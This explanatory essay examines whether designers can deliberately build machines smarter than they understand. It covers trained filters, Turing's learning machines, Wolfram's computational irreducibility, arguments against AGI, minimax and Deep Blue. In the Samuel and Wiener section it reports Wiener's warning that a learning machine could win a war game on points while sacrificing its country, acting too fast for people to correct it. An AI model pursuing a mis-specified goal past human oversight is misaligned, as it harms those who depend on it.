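# Human understanding as a limit on the intelligence people can design into machines

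## Two ways to make a machine do something: writing the steps and training

Engineers usually choose a machine's parts because they can foresee what each part will do and how the parts will work together. Clocks, bridges and payroll programs are designed this way, which is a large part of why people can rely on them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that this practice also limits what people can design. If designers can use only what they can foresee, they cannot deliberately design a machine they cannot understand, and a more capable machine has to come about in some other way or in small steps. Critics answer that designers need only a sound method or a checked result, or that automatic training already produces capable machines that nobody fully understands.

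The machines at issue are mostly at or above the human level. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, for example, uses the term for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. *Superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual tasks.

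### A spam filter, written and trained

An email filter sorts messages into wanted mail and spam. A programmer who writes one by hand might settle on these rules:

- Deliver any message whose sender is in the address book.
- Give any other message two points if it contains the word "prize", one point if it has more than three exclamation marks, and three points if a link shows one address and opens another.
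- Put the message in the spam folder if it has four points or more.

The programmer had a reason for every line. She wrote the link rule, for example, because fraudsters disguise links. If a harmless newsletter ends up in the spam folder, she can find the line responsible and change it. But she can write down only what she has thought of. A message with "prize" and a disguised link scores five points and goes to the spam folder, but the same message with "pr1ze" scores three and reaches the inbox. Messages like this will keep getting through until she notices the trick.

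To train a filter instead, she collects ten thousand example messages that people have marked as spam or wanted. She gives every word a *weight*, a number that starts at zero. The program adds the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum, z, into a probability that the message is spam: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of zero gives a probability of one half.

She also needs a measure of how badly the filter is doing, called the *loss*. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. If that probability is 0.99, the loss on the message is 0.01. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. After each message, the program changes the weight of every word in it by 0.1 × (y − p), where y is 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail. This formula, derived using calculus, moves the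 weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The programmer picks the step size, which is 0.1 here.

Suppose the first message is "claim your prize", marked as spam. All weights are zero, so p is 0.5 and the weight of each of the three words rises by 0.05. The second message, "your invoice", is wanted. Its sum is 0.05, which makes p about 0.51, and the weights of both words fall by about 0.051. "Your" is now back near zero, as it should be for a word that appears in both kinds of mail, while "claim" and "prize" still have positive weights and "invoice" has a negative one. After ten thousand messages, the filter has thousands of weights that nobody chose. If training continues on new mail and spammers switch to "pr1ze", the weight of that word rises as soon as people mark such messages as spam, even if the programmer has never heard of the trick.

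She still picked the examples, the loss, the step size and the form of the sum, but she did not decide what counts as a sign of spam.

This filter is close to the smallest possible *neural network*. In a larger one, many units each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, pass the result through a simple curve and send it to another layer, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights together. Anyone can read the small filter because each weight belongs to a word, whereas a weight in the middle of a large network links one unit to another and has no label. Most of the difficulty of reading a large network therefore comes from its size and layering, not from training alone.

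### Loss and perplexity in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained by the same kind of procedure, but the label is the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. The loss is the average, over all the tokens, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of that loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random among four equally likely tokens.

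In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that most of the techniques in modern AI harness what comes out of a simpler and "less interpretable" process, the training of a predictor. From afar, he wrote, modern AI might still look like earlier software, a collection of techniques for particular abilities. He reported that the loss on OpenAI's own program code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall in perplexity from GPT-3.5 to that model looks small, from roughly 2.7 to 2.1 if the logarithms are natural ones.

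Loss measures prediction, though, and two models with the same loss can differ considerably in what they can do, as Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, pointed out in reply. According to his figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. He attributes the difference to further training by trial and reward, which he says can raise a model's abilities without changing this loss.

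### Three senses of understanding

People who disagree about whether anyone "understands" a machine often mean different things by the word. *Understanding the method* means knowing why a procedure works, even without knowing what it will output in each case. *Understanding the behaviour* means being able to predict what a system will do in a given situation. *Understanding the mechanism* means knowing which internal parts of a finished system produce a given output, and how. The programmer who wrote the filter by hand has all three kinds of understanding, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

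An engineer can understand how training works without being able to predict what the trained machine will do. She knows why the formula lowers the loss, but before she has run it, she cannot say whether a message about the prizes in a school raffle will get through. The same gap exists at the largest scale. OpenAI knew how to lower the loss, but Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying more bluntly that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would fall where on the scale.

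A person can also know what a machine does without knowing anything about how it works. An office worker who has used an email filter for a year knows that it lets the supplier's invoices through and blocks raffle announcements, though she has never seen its weights. Her knowledge comes from past cases, so it is reliable only to the extent that new mail resembles the old.

Someone can also understand how a machine reached a result without being able to predict it or knowing why the machine was designed that way. With the word-weight filter, an engineer can list afterwards exactly which words pushed a message over the threshold, and by how much. But to say beforehand whether a six-hundred-word message will cross it, she has to add up the weights, which is running the filter rather than predicting its result. And a technician who inherits the handwritten rules can point to the line that blocked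 a message (mechanism) without knowing why the author thought a disguised link was worth three points (method).

Engineers know a fair amount about the method of training, and they learn about a network's behaviour by testing it. The mechanism of a large network is the hardest of the three to understand, and a field of research called *interpretability* tries to explain a trained model's outputs by its internal parts. The claim that "nobody understands neural networks" is therefore too broad to argue about, because it doesn't distinguish between method, behaviour and mechanism.

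### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answers

The dispute dates back to at least the 1840s, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

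Lovelace thought that someone had to understand the method, but that the user did not need to know the results in advance, since the purpose of the engine was to produce them. Elsewhere in the notes she observed that nobody needs to have worked out a formula before the engine solves it, as long as somebody knows the series of operations to go through. Her main example was a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical series. The same twenty-five operation cards would work for every number in the sequence, however far the engine went.

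In a February 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), the British mathematician Alan Turing granted that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail, where the user "fully understands what in principle is going on all the time". He asked whether this had to remain so, and imagined a machine that could change its own instructions. After the machine had run for some time, its instructions might be unrecognisable but still do useful work, perhaps more efficiently than before. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

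The same lecture contains Turing's remark on infallibility. Logicians had shown that for certain systems of logic no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine that never errs must sometimes give no answer. The objection was that a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually find the answer. Turing replied that the mathematician makes mistakes along the way, and that it is only fair to allow the machine some too: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that several mathematical theorems amount to almost exactly that. The remark is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. A pocket calculator can be infallible at addition, and the remark applies only to a machine that must never be wrong and must also settle every question in a rich enough field.

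In a 1948 report for his employer, the National Physical Laboratory, later printed by Copeland, Turing contrasted machines designed for a definite purpose with what he called *unorganised machines*, which are put together from standard parts in a comparatively unsystematic way. His simplest kind was a network of identical units, each taking its two inputs from other units picked at random. At each tick of a clock, a unit outputs 0 if both inputs were 1, and 1 otherwise. The behaviour is trivial with five units but can become very complicated with a large number. Turing thought such a network was about the simplest model of a nervous system. He added that two people might disagree about whether the same machine was organised.

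He then asked how a teacher might organise such a machine from outside. One version begins with an incomplete table of instructions. Whenever the machine reaches a gap, it fills it with a random, tentative entry. A "pain" signal from the teacher erases all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Working on paper, Turing gave one of these machines an external memory and organised it until it could carry out any program. According to Copeland, neural networks were not simulated on a computer until 1954, and those simulations had at most 128 neurons. Copeland also found that Turing had misjudged what his own networks could do. Turing had claimed that networks with switchable connections could do any job if they had enough units, but as he defined them they cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, though this is simple to fix.

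The 1948 report also addressed the objection that a machine's intelligence merely reflects its creator's. Turing compared this to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would have foreseen very broadly what the pupil might do, but would not expect to foresee the details.

Two years later he gave a practical reason for teaching a machine rather than writing out its whole program. Turing (1950) reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program able to pass for a human in conversation, if they threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he wrote. He proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learnt, and try another. This resembles evolution, but Turing expected the experimenter's foresight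 to make it faster, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He thought Lovelace's dictum looked strange given the teacher's ignorance. He was also willing to count as a machine something that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, since they may have used a largely experimental method.

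Turing could not perfectly foresee what written programs would do either. He reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to an assumption to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone, that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He knew its method because he had written it, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers alone to predict a new one.

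In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing proposed having a competent schoolmaster teach the machine and forbidding him any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. A mechanic would keep it running but take no part in the lessons. Turing wanted to prevent fraud, since someone who knew the inner workings could use the lessons to build the machine into a form he had planned beforehand. Turing considered this almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Because the rule was meant only to test the mechanic's honesty, he saw no need for it while the work was still experimental. The teaching method itself did not require the teacher to be ignorant of how the machine worked.

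## The argument that designers are confined to behaviour they can foresee

Turing was willing to do without the clear mental picture of a machine's state that programmers usually aim for. People who insist on keeping it may face a limit on what they can build, according to an argument that usually appears in looser forms. A reconstruction in steps looks like this:

1. Reliable engineering uses parts whose behaviour the engineer can foresee.
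2. To design a system deliberately is to choose its parts because one foresees what each will do and how they will work together.
3. Whatever a designer can foresee lies within what that designer can comprehend.
4. So deliberate design stops where the designer's comprehension stops.

The second premise mostly defines what it means to design something. Someone who connects components at random until a radio happens to play has built a radio, but has not designed it in this sense. The argument therefore leaves open other ways of getting a capable machine, including training, evolution and luck. The premises also don't mention intelligence. The conclusion that people cannot deliberately design a machine more intelligent than themselves needs a further premise, that people could not understand such a machine, and a critic could reject this while accepting the other three.

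### The programs that engineers pick

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has made the strongest case that engineers are confined to behaviour they can foresee. In *Approaches to Complexity Engineering* (1986), he observed that conventional engineers strictly plan how every component will behave in detail, and that the behaviour of the whole must stay simple enough to predict completely. The moving parts of most machines repeat the same motion, for example, and each step of an ordinary program performs one operation on a few pieces of data. The same components could behave in much more complicated ways, but nobody yet knew the principles for using that behaviour. Brains were a reason to think such principles exist, since they seem to consist of quite simple components and could do far more than any artificial system of the time.

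In an interview about AI, published as *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (1998), Wolfram called engineers' habit of setting things up so that they can foresee how everything will work "a very limiting thing". In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he gave a reason why people rarely notice this limit. He says engineering leads most people to expect that a complicated result needs a complicated plan. But engineers have always picked programs whose behaviour they can "readily foresee", so their experience covers only a small and unusual part of all possible programs.

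Wolfram's evidence comes mostly from *cellular automata*, which are among the simplest programs studied. In one kind, the program starts with a row of square cells, each black or white. A rule sets the colour of each cell in the next row based on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of black and white, so a complete rule is a list of eight colours, and there are only 256 such rules. A review of Wolfram's work in The New York Review of Books describes one of them starting from a single black cell. Not much has happened after twenty steps, but after a few hundred the pattern has a rich structure that few people would guess from the list of eight colours. It is neither regular nor completely random, with a foamy strip at the left edge, bands of greater and lesser density, and a jumble of black and white cells.

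### Computational irreducibility

A person can calculate where the minute hand of a clock will point a million minutes after noon without waiting to see. Dividing a million by sixty leaves a remainder of forty, so the hand will point to forty minutes past. The clock is computationally reducible because the formula gives the answer with far less work than running the clock. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it allows no such short cut, so that the only way to learn the outcome is to run every step. He argues in *A New Kind of Science* that for many common systems no formula could replace a computer simulation, although scientists had usually assumed that simulation was just a convenient substitute for a formula.

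He argues that some systems must be like this. A *universal* system is one that can imitate any other, as a general-purpose computer can run any program. Suppose someone builds a predictor that works out what any system will do faster than the system does it. The universal system could imitate the predictor. To stay ahead of the universal system, the predictor would then have to finish before itself, which is impossible.

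This rules out a predictor that beats every system every time, but it doesn't show which particular systems are irreducible. For that, Wolfram relies on his *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, the broader thesis that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, a brain can predict such an automaton no better than another automaton could. But the principle is a conjecture. Wolfram described particular systems as "probably" irreducible in 1986 and "no doubt" irreducible in the later book, and neither statement is a proof.

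Even an irreducible system has some features that people can predict. Wolfram calls these *pockets of computational reducibility* and holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them. Suppose, for example, that a cellular automaton's rule keeps a cell white whenever that cell and both its neighbours are white. A pattern that starts from one black cell can then spread by at most one cell in each direction per step. Whatever the rest of the rule is, people can therefore predict without running the automaton that after forty steps every cell more than forty places from the start will still be white. Wolfram thinks that technological progress depends largely on finding such pockets. He gives the example of a donkey, which has complicated internal workings but which people discovered could pull a cart.

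Wolfram concludes that if an AI system or its environment is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that the system will never do anything bad, because some surprise always remains possible. The only systematic way to avoid surprise is to build a system that is not irreducible, and such a system "can't make use of the full power of computation". In 1986 he had made the related argument that predictability is a sign of inefficiency, because if someone can predict a machine by a short cut, another machine could reach the same result with less work.

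However, designers usually need to rule out only certain surprises. Imagine traffic lights timed by a program so complicated that nobody can predict them from one minute to the next. If a separate switch physically cuts the power to one road's green light whenever the crossing road's is on, the two roads never have green together, whatever the program does.

Wolfram accepts that foresight confines conventional engineers, but he does not conclude that machines can go no further. His 1986 paper proposed that engineers specify only the general or approximate behaviour of the whole system, instead of the precise behaviour of every component. He pointed out that natural systems can be dependable overall even when their details are unpredictable. People can recognise an object in a distorted image, for example, and losing a few neurons presumably makes no difference, whereas the failure of one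 element in a typical program often stops everything.

### A pattern that lives for exactly 40 steps

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* gives an example of what that other kind of engineering can produce. The cells now have three colours, one of them white. Three neighbouring cells can have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 colour combinations, so a rule is a list of 27 outcomes. The goal is a rule whose pattern starts from a single coloured cell, lasts exactly 40 steps and then dies out, leaving only white cells.

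The search begins with a rule that makes any pattern disappear at once. At each turn, the program changes one of the rule's 27 outcomes at random and runs the new rule from the beginning. If the pattern's lifetime is further from 40 steps than before, the program discards the change. Most changes fail this test, but useful ones accumulate until the pattern lasts exactly 40 steps.

Wolfram (2024), in *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, describes a very similar search in more detail. The goal is a pattern that lives as long as possible without living for ever. Three white cells must always produce a white one, which leaves 26 outcomes free to change. Each can change to either of two other colours, so any rule has 52 possible single changes. There are 3²⁶ possible rules, or about 2.5 trillion. The program keeps changes that lengthen the pattern's life and neutral changes that don't affect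 it. The neutral changes turned out to be critical, because several can build up until one more change makes the pattern live longer. In one of the long-lived rules, only 18 of the 26 outcomes were ever used. The other eight could have any colours, so 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules produce the same picture.

The search went through long stretches without progress, then improved suddenly. Wolfram saw no sign in 100 runs that it gets stuck permanently, and some searches reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps. He attributes this to irreducibility, which he thinks makes the behaviour of neighbouring rules so varied that there is nearly always a way to progress. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) has since extended the setup to populations of automata.

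Different runs reached 40 steps with quite different rules, and according to Wolfram none of them seems to use a clear "mechanical procedure" of the kind an engineer might construct. The pattern becomes complicated and happens to die out at the right time. Anyone can read all 27 outcomes in a rule and work through the 40 rows by hand. But no one chose any of the outcomes for a purpose, and the only available explanation for any of them is that the search kept it.

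An engineer can easily design a pattern that lives for exactly 40 steps if she may use more colours. She numbers the colours from 0, which is white, to 40, and starts with one cell of colour 40. Every cell lowers its own number by one at each step until it reaches 0, so it is easy to see why the pattern lasts 40 steps. The design needs 41 colours instead of three, which fits Wolfram's remark about predictability and inefficiency. In this case at least, a design that people can follow is less efficient but still achieves the goal.

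Wolfram himself reports a similar case, in which each position in a grid uses one of two rules and the goal is a pattern that lasts for 50 steps. A person can construct a simple solution by using the second rule at a single, well-chosen position. Random changes usually miss this solution and arrive at something complicated. So a search result that nobody can explain is not evidence that there is no result that people can explain.

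A search through every possible rule gives the argument better support. There are about two billion rules with two colours and a neighbourhood of five cells, and about 75 million of them produce patterns that eventually die out. Wolfram could imagine that someone had designed the pattern that lives for 151 steps on purpose. Another behaves in an apparently random way for 308 steps and then happens to stop. Because the search covered every rule, he infers that a pattern in this space must be complicated to live for more than 100 steps. If so, a designer who used only these rules and accepted only simple patterns could not make one that lived that long.

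His later work makes the contrast between design and search less sharp. In *What's Special about Life?*, published in November 2025, Wolfram returned to automata he had evolved for particular goals. According to daily.dev's summary, these automata show mechanism-like features whatever the goal, and a goal that is simple to state pushes the search towards pockets of reducibility. If that holds more widely, a system evolved or trained for a simple purpose may be easier to understand than the 40-step patterns suggest.

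### Whether unforeseeable means more intelligent

None of these automata is intelligent in any ordinary sense. The rule with eight colours cannot answer a question or recognise a face, yet no one can foresee its pattern without running it. A system's behaviour can therefore be unforeseeable even if the system is no smarter than the person who wrote it.

Wolfram might object that the automaton is more sophisticated than it looks, since his principle makes human minds computationally equivalent even to some simple programs. But if a mind and a tiny automaton are equal in computational sophistication, that sophistication cannot be what makes one machine more intelligent than another, which weakens the link the argument needs. Wolfram himself writes that ChatGPT is interesting because it was trained on billions of pages of human text, whereas an untrained network of the same structure would also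 compute something, but nothing that people care about.

Irreducibility also limits everyone equally, whereas the limit in the reconstructed argument is supposed to depend on the designer's comprehension, so that a cleverer designer could go further. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that people and AI systems alike have to do the computational work to find out what an irreducible system will do. Even a superintelligence would have to run the automaton.

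It is also unclear whether intelligence needs much irreducible computation. Wolfram notes that most neural networks pass the input through their layers only once, which makes the computation too shallow to be irreducible. ChatGPT feeds its own text back in as it writes, so it or a larger system like it could in principle perform any computation, but in 2023 he thought that in practice it performed almost only shallow ones. He suspected the same of brains. Later models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer probably compute more deeply. Even so, if he was right about brains, a designer could give up the full power of computation and still have enough for human-level intelligence. Nobody could foresee ChatGPT's answers in detail either, so a system can be unforeseeable in practice simply because it is very large.

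The third premise therefore needs its own defence, because irreducibility does not support it. The automata show that people can understand a rule completely and still not foresee what it will produce, whereas the premise is that people can foresee only what they comprehend. If "comprehend" means understanding the behaviour, the premise is true but almost empty, because it means only that people can predict only what they can predict. If it means understanding the mechanism, there are many counterexamples. Smiths hardened steel by plunging it red-hot into water for many centuries before anyone could explain what happened to the crystals, and they foresaw the result well enough to design swords around it.

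The best defence of the premise is probably that a designer cannot learn from experience with separate parts how they will behave together. A smith knows what quenching does to a blade because he has quenched many blades. Someone who combines a thousand new components that all affect one another has no such experience, so she can foresee the result only if she understands why the components behave as they do. The premise is thus most plausible for new systems with many closely connected parts. It is much weaker where a designer can test the combination, or can keep the parts separate enough that each behaves in the finished system as it did alone.

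### The claim that no route leads to general intelligence

Even if the reconstructed argument succeeds, people could still train or evolve what they cannot design. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny this as well. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In slightly shortened form, their argument is:

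- AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
- The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- No one can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and add that engineers will never reach even the general intelligence of a crow. In an earlier paper, *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they had argued that engineers could not match even the intelligence of insects.

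They use "complex" to mean more than complicated, and they contrast complex systems with what they call *logic systems*, such as a working steam engine. A fixed list of variables describes the engine. It is also *ergodic*, which means that over a long time it spends time in each region of its possible states in proportion to the region's size, so a long enough record is a fair sample of what it can do. And it works in much the same way wherever it is. Children in a school playground differ in all these respects. They invent new games, their patterns of play can change at any moment for many reasons, and they behave differently when their surroundings change.

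Landgrebe and Smith count a trained neural network as a logic system because it is an algorithm, however long. They think engineers can always give a mathematical model of a device that works as intended, even if they found the device by trial and error. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that mathematical model would be the network itself, with its 175 billion adjustable numbers. They concede that such algorithms are often so large that it is fruitless to look for an explanation of them. Engineers could therefore have the foresight Landgrebe and Smith demand and still build a machine that no person understands, so the argument differs from one about the limits of a designer's mind.

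They reject training for another reason. A network learns from samples, and no sample of a non-ergodic process is representative. Recorded conversations can therefore never adequately train a machine to hold real ones. Eventually, and probably soon, it will fail in a way that no person would. They applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, which would meet situations absent from their training data, whether in dense San Francisco traffic or on the mountain passes near Lake Tahoe.

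Landgrebe and Smith also reject evolution in software as a route to machine intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that since evolution produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive that every living thing has, or how to reproduce the pressures of natural selection outside very artificial conditions. They also consider evolution more complex than the intelligence it produced, so emulating evolution would be harder than emulating intelligence.

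### Does anyone need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, examined the book's argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes two claims that "cannot" could express. The *Epistemic Cannot* is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, while the *Logical Cannot* is that no such method can exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but that their evidence supports only the first.

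Their example of a mathematical impossibility is the proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. Instead, the authors go through existing methods one by one, and for future methods they rely on the judgement of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

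Rapaport also asks why anyone should need such an exact model. One program *simulates* another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same internal steps. Many AI researchers want only simulation. Human intelligence also varies, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within its range. People drive, talk and plan with very incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport thinks this may even be necessary, because an agent that considered everything would be too overwhelmed to act. On this view, a self-driving car needs only to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even if no one can prove mathematically that it is safe. He compares the book's argument to the claim that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when they can in fact go by rocket.

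Landgrebe and Smith can answer part of this. They ask for a model that enables prediction, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon takes to mean prediction that is accurate enough for the task at hand rather than perfect. But Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, finds a gap in their argument even on this more generous reading. Meteorologists cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, yet they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Likewise, a model that cannot predict what a particular brain will do might still have human-level intelligence. Simon also doubts that only living or natural things are complex in the book's sense. He points to cellular automata and to neural networks during training, whose parameters keep changing and which often get stuck in one region of their possible states.

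These replies show that nobody has proved a generally intelligent machine impossible. They leave open whether anyone could build one, and Rapaport did not think that language models were close. In 2023 he wrote that programs such as ChatGPT only appear to understand and reason, and that researchers would probably have to combine statistical learning with other methods.

Since then, several of the more specific predictions have failed. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2021 that chatbots still could not book a flight smoothly, that no machine could be built to converse spontaneously for long, and that large trained models do not generalise. By late 2026, language models hold long conversations on nearly any subject, carry out errands such as booking travel, and have produced the groundbreaking mathematics that Pachocki described. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers through San Francisco, although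 that does not show they can handle mountain passes.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument unchanged in the book's second edition, and a description of that edition presents the argument as already applying to large language models. Their conclusion may still be true of AGI in a demanding sense, because no one has shown that a machine can cope with the full range of problems people face. But they defined AGI partly by how well a system copes with such problems, so objecting that language models lack real understanding is not enough to show that they fail that part of the definition. The progress since 2021 counts most heavily against the premise that AGI requires an emulation of the brain, because the companies that built language models had no predictive model of the human brain and did not try to make one.

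## The reply that a known method or a checked result is enough

The reconstructed argument requires a designer who can foresee how the parts of a machine will behave together, and Landgrebe and Smith require a model that predicts a brain. Many computer scientists would reply that designers need much less than this. A programmer who knows why a procedure works can trust it to find answers she would never have found on her own. If she can check an answer, she may not need to know how the machine arrived at it.

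### A game small enough to search by hand

Ann and Ben share a counter that shows a single digit, starting at 7. At each turn a player adds 1, adds 3 or doubles the number, and the counter keeps only the last digit, so adding 3 to 8 gives 1. Ann moves first, and each player has two turns. Ann's score is the final digit, which she wants to be high and Ben wants to be low.

Ann can move to 8 by adding 1, to 0 by adding 3 or to 4 by doubling. A beginner would probably choose 8, the highest of the three. Someone who considers Ben's reply would choose 4, because Ben can then only make it 5, 7 or 8. He could turn an 8 into a 1, or keep a 0 at 0 by doubling it. Moving to 0 looks like a blunder by either reasoning.

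A programmer can settle the question with *minimax*, a procedure that chess programs also use. Three moves at each of four turns make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 end positions, and the program works backwards from them:

- For Ben's last turn, it keeps the lowest digit in each group of three, which leaves 27 numbers.
- For Ann's second turn, it keeps the highest in each group of three, which leaves nine.
- For Ben's first turn, it keeps the lowest again, which leaves three.
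- For Ann's first turn, it picks the move with the highest of these three numbers.

Suppose Ann doubles to 4 and Ben adds 1 to make 5. Ann can now move to 6, 8 or 0. Ben can bring a 6 down to 2, an 8 down to 1, and leave a 0 where it is. Ann therefore moves to 6 and scores 2. The same calculation gives her score for each of the nine ways the first two turns can go:

| Ann's first move | Ben adds 1 | Ben adds 3 | Ben doubles | Ann is sure of |
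|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 (counter at 8) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Add 3 (counter at 0) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Double (counter at 4) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Ann's best opening is the apparent blunder. Doubling, which looked best with one reply in view, is the worst of the three.

The programmer could have written this procedure without playing the game. She knows why it works, yet she would have rejected the winning move if a friend had suggested it. Whether she designed the program deliberately depends on what a designer has to foresee. She foresaw that each step would keep the highest or the lowest number, and that together the steps would return the best score Ann can be sure of, but she did not foresee which move would achieve that score. The reconstructed argument rules out her program only if designers must foresee individual outputs, and by that standard nobody could design a pocket calculator.

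The example is easier for the method than most real problems. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so four turns lead to about 1.5 million positions, and a game often lasts eighty turns or more. A chess program therefore has to stop searching long before the end and estimate who is ahead, and knowing why minimax works does not show that the estimate is good.

### Samuel, Wiener and Deep Blue

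Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had to find such an estimate for checkers in the 1950s. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. Samuel listed 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and let the program find most of the weights. It scored the current position directly, then compared that score with the one it got by looking several moves ahead. If the two differed, it changed the weights to bring the direct score closer to the other. Samuel kept the weight on being ahead in pieces fixed, because otherwise nothing would have determined whether a high score meant winning or losing. He reported in 1959 that a program could learn to play better than its author after eight or ten hours of play.

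Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought results like this were a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he predicted that learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers." He held that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that they may act so fast that people who could in principle criticise a decision do so too late. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

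Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules he set. He held this view for a long time. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed, in contrast to the 1960 one, and regretted Wiener's later "obsession with the dangers of automation".

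Samuel and Wiener did not disagree about what the checkers program could do. In the counter game, the rules and the procedure together determine that Ann should add 3, so in Samuel's sense the programmer put that move in. But putting a move in this way does not help the programmer know it beforehand, and Wiener was worried about people who do not know beforehand. Samuel's remark about intentions is more useful. He could state his program's goal because he had set the weight on pieces himself.

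Arthur Samuel could not say how well his checkers program would play. It won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, in 1962. In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, two of the best players in the world.

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them on roughly 8,000 features, most of which its designers had chosen and adjusted with the help of grandmasters. The designers were far weaker players than Kasparov, but they combined parts whose purposes they knew into a machine that played chess better than any person. If the supposed limit on deliberate design is a limit on how well the machine can perform, Deep Blue is a counterexample, though only for a task whose aim can be stated in a sentence.

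The first game of the match also shows the risk of reading too much into a surprising move. Near the end, Deep Blue made a rook move that Kasparov's team could not explain and reportedly took as a sign of very deep calculation. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, later said that a bug had made it choose the move at random.

### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Deep Blue's designers had to decide that their machine was ready without knowing what it would play. *Vinge's principle*, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, extends this to any agent that designs another. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a formulation in which the designer must approve the design "without knowing the other agent's exact future actions." The paper also quotes a description of *Vingean uncertainty*, in which an observer grows less confident about a program's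 exact actions, but more confident about their outcome, as the program becomes more intelligent.

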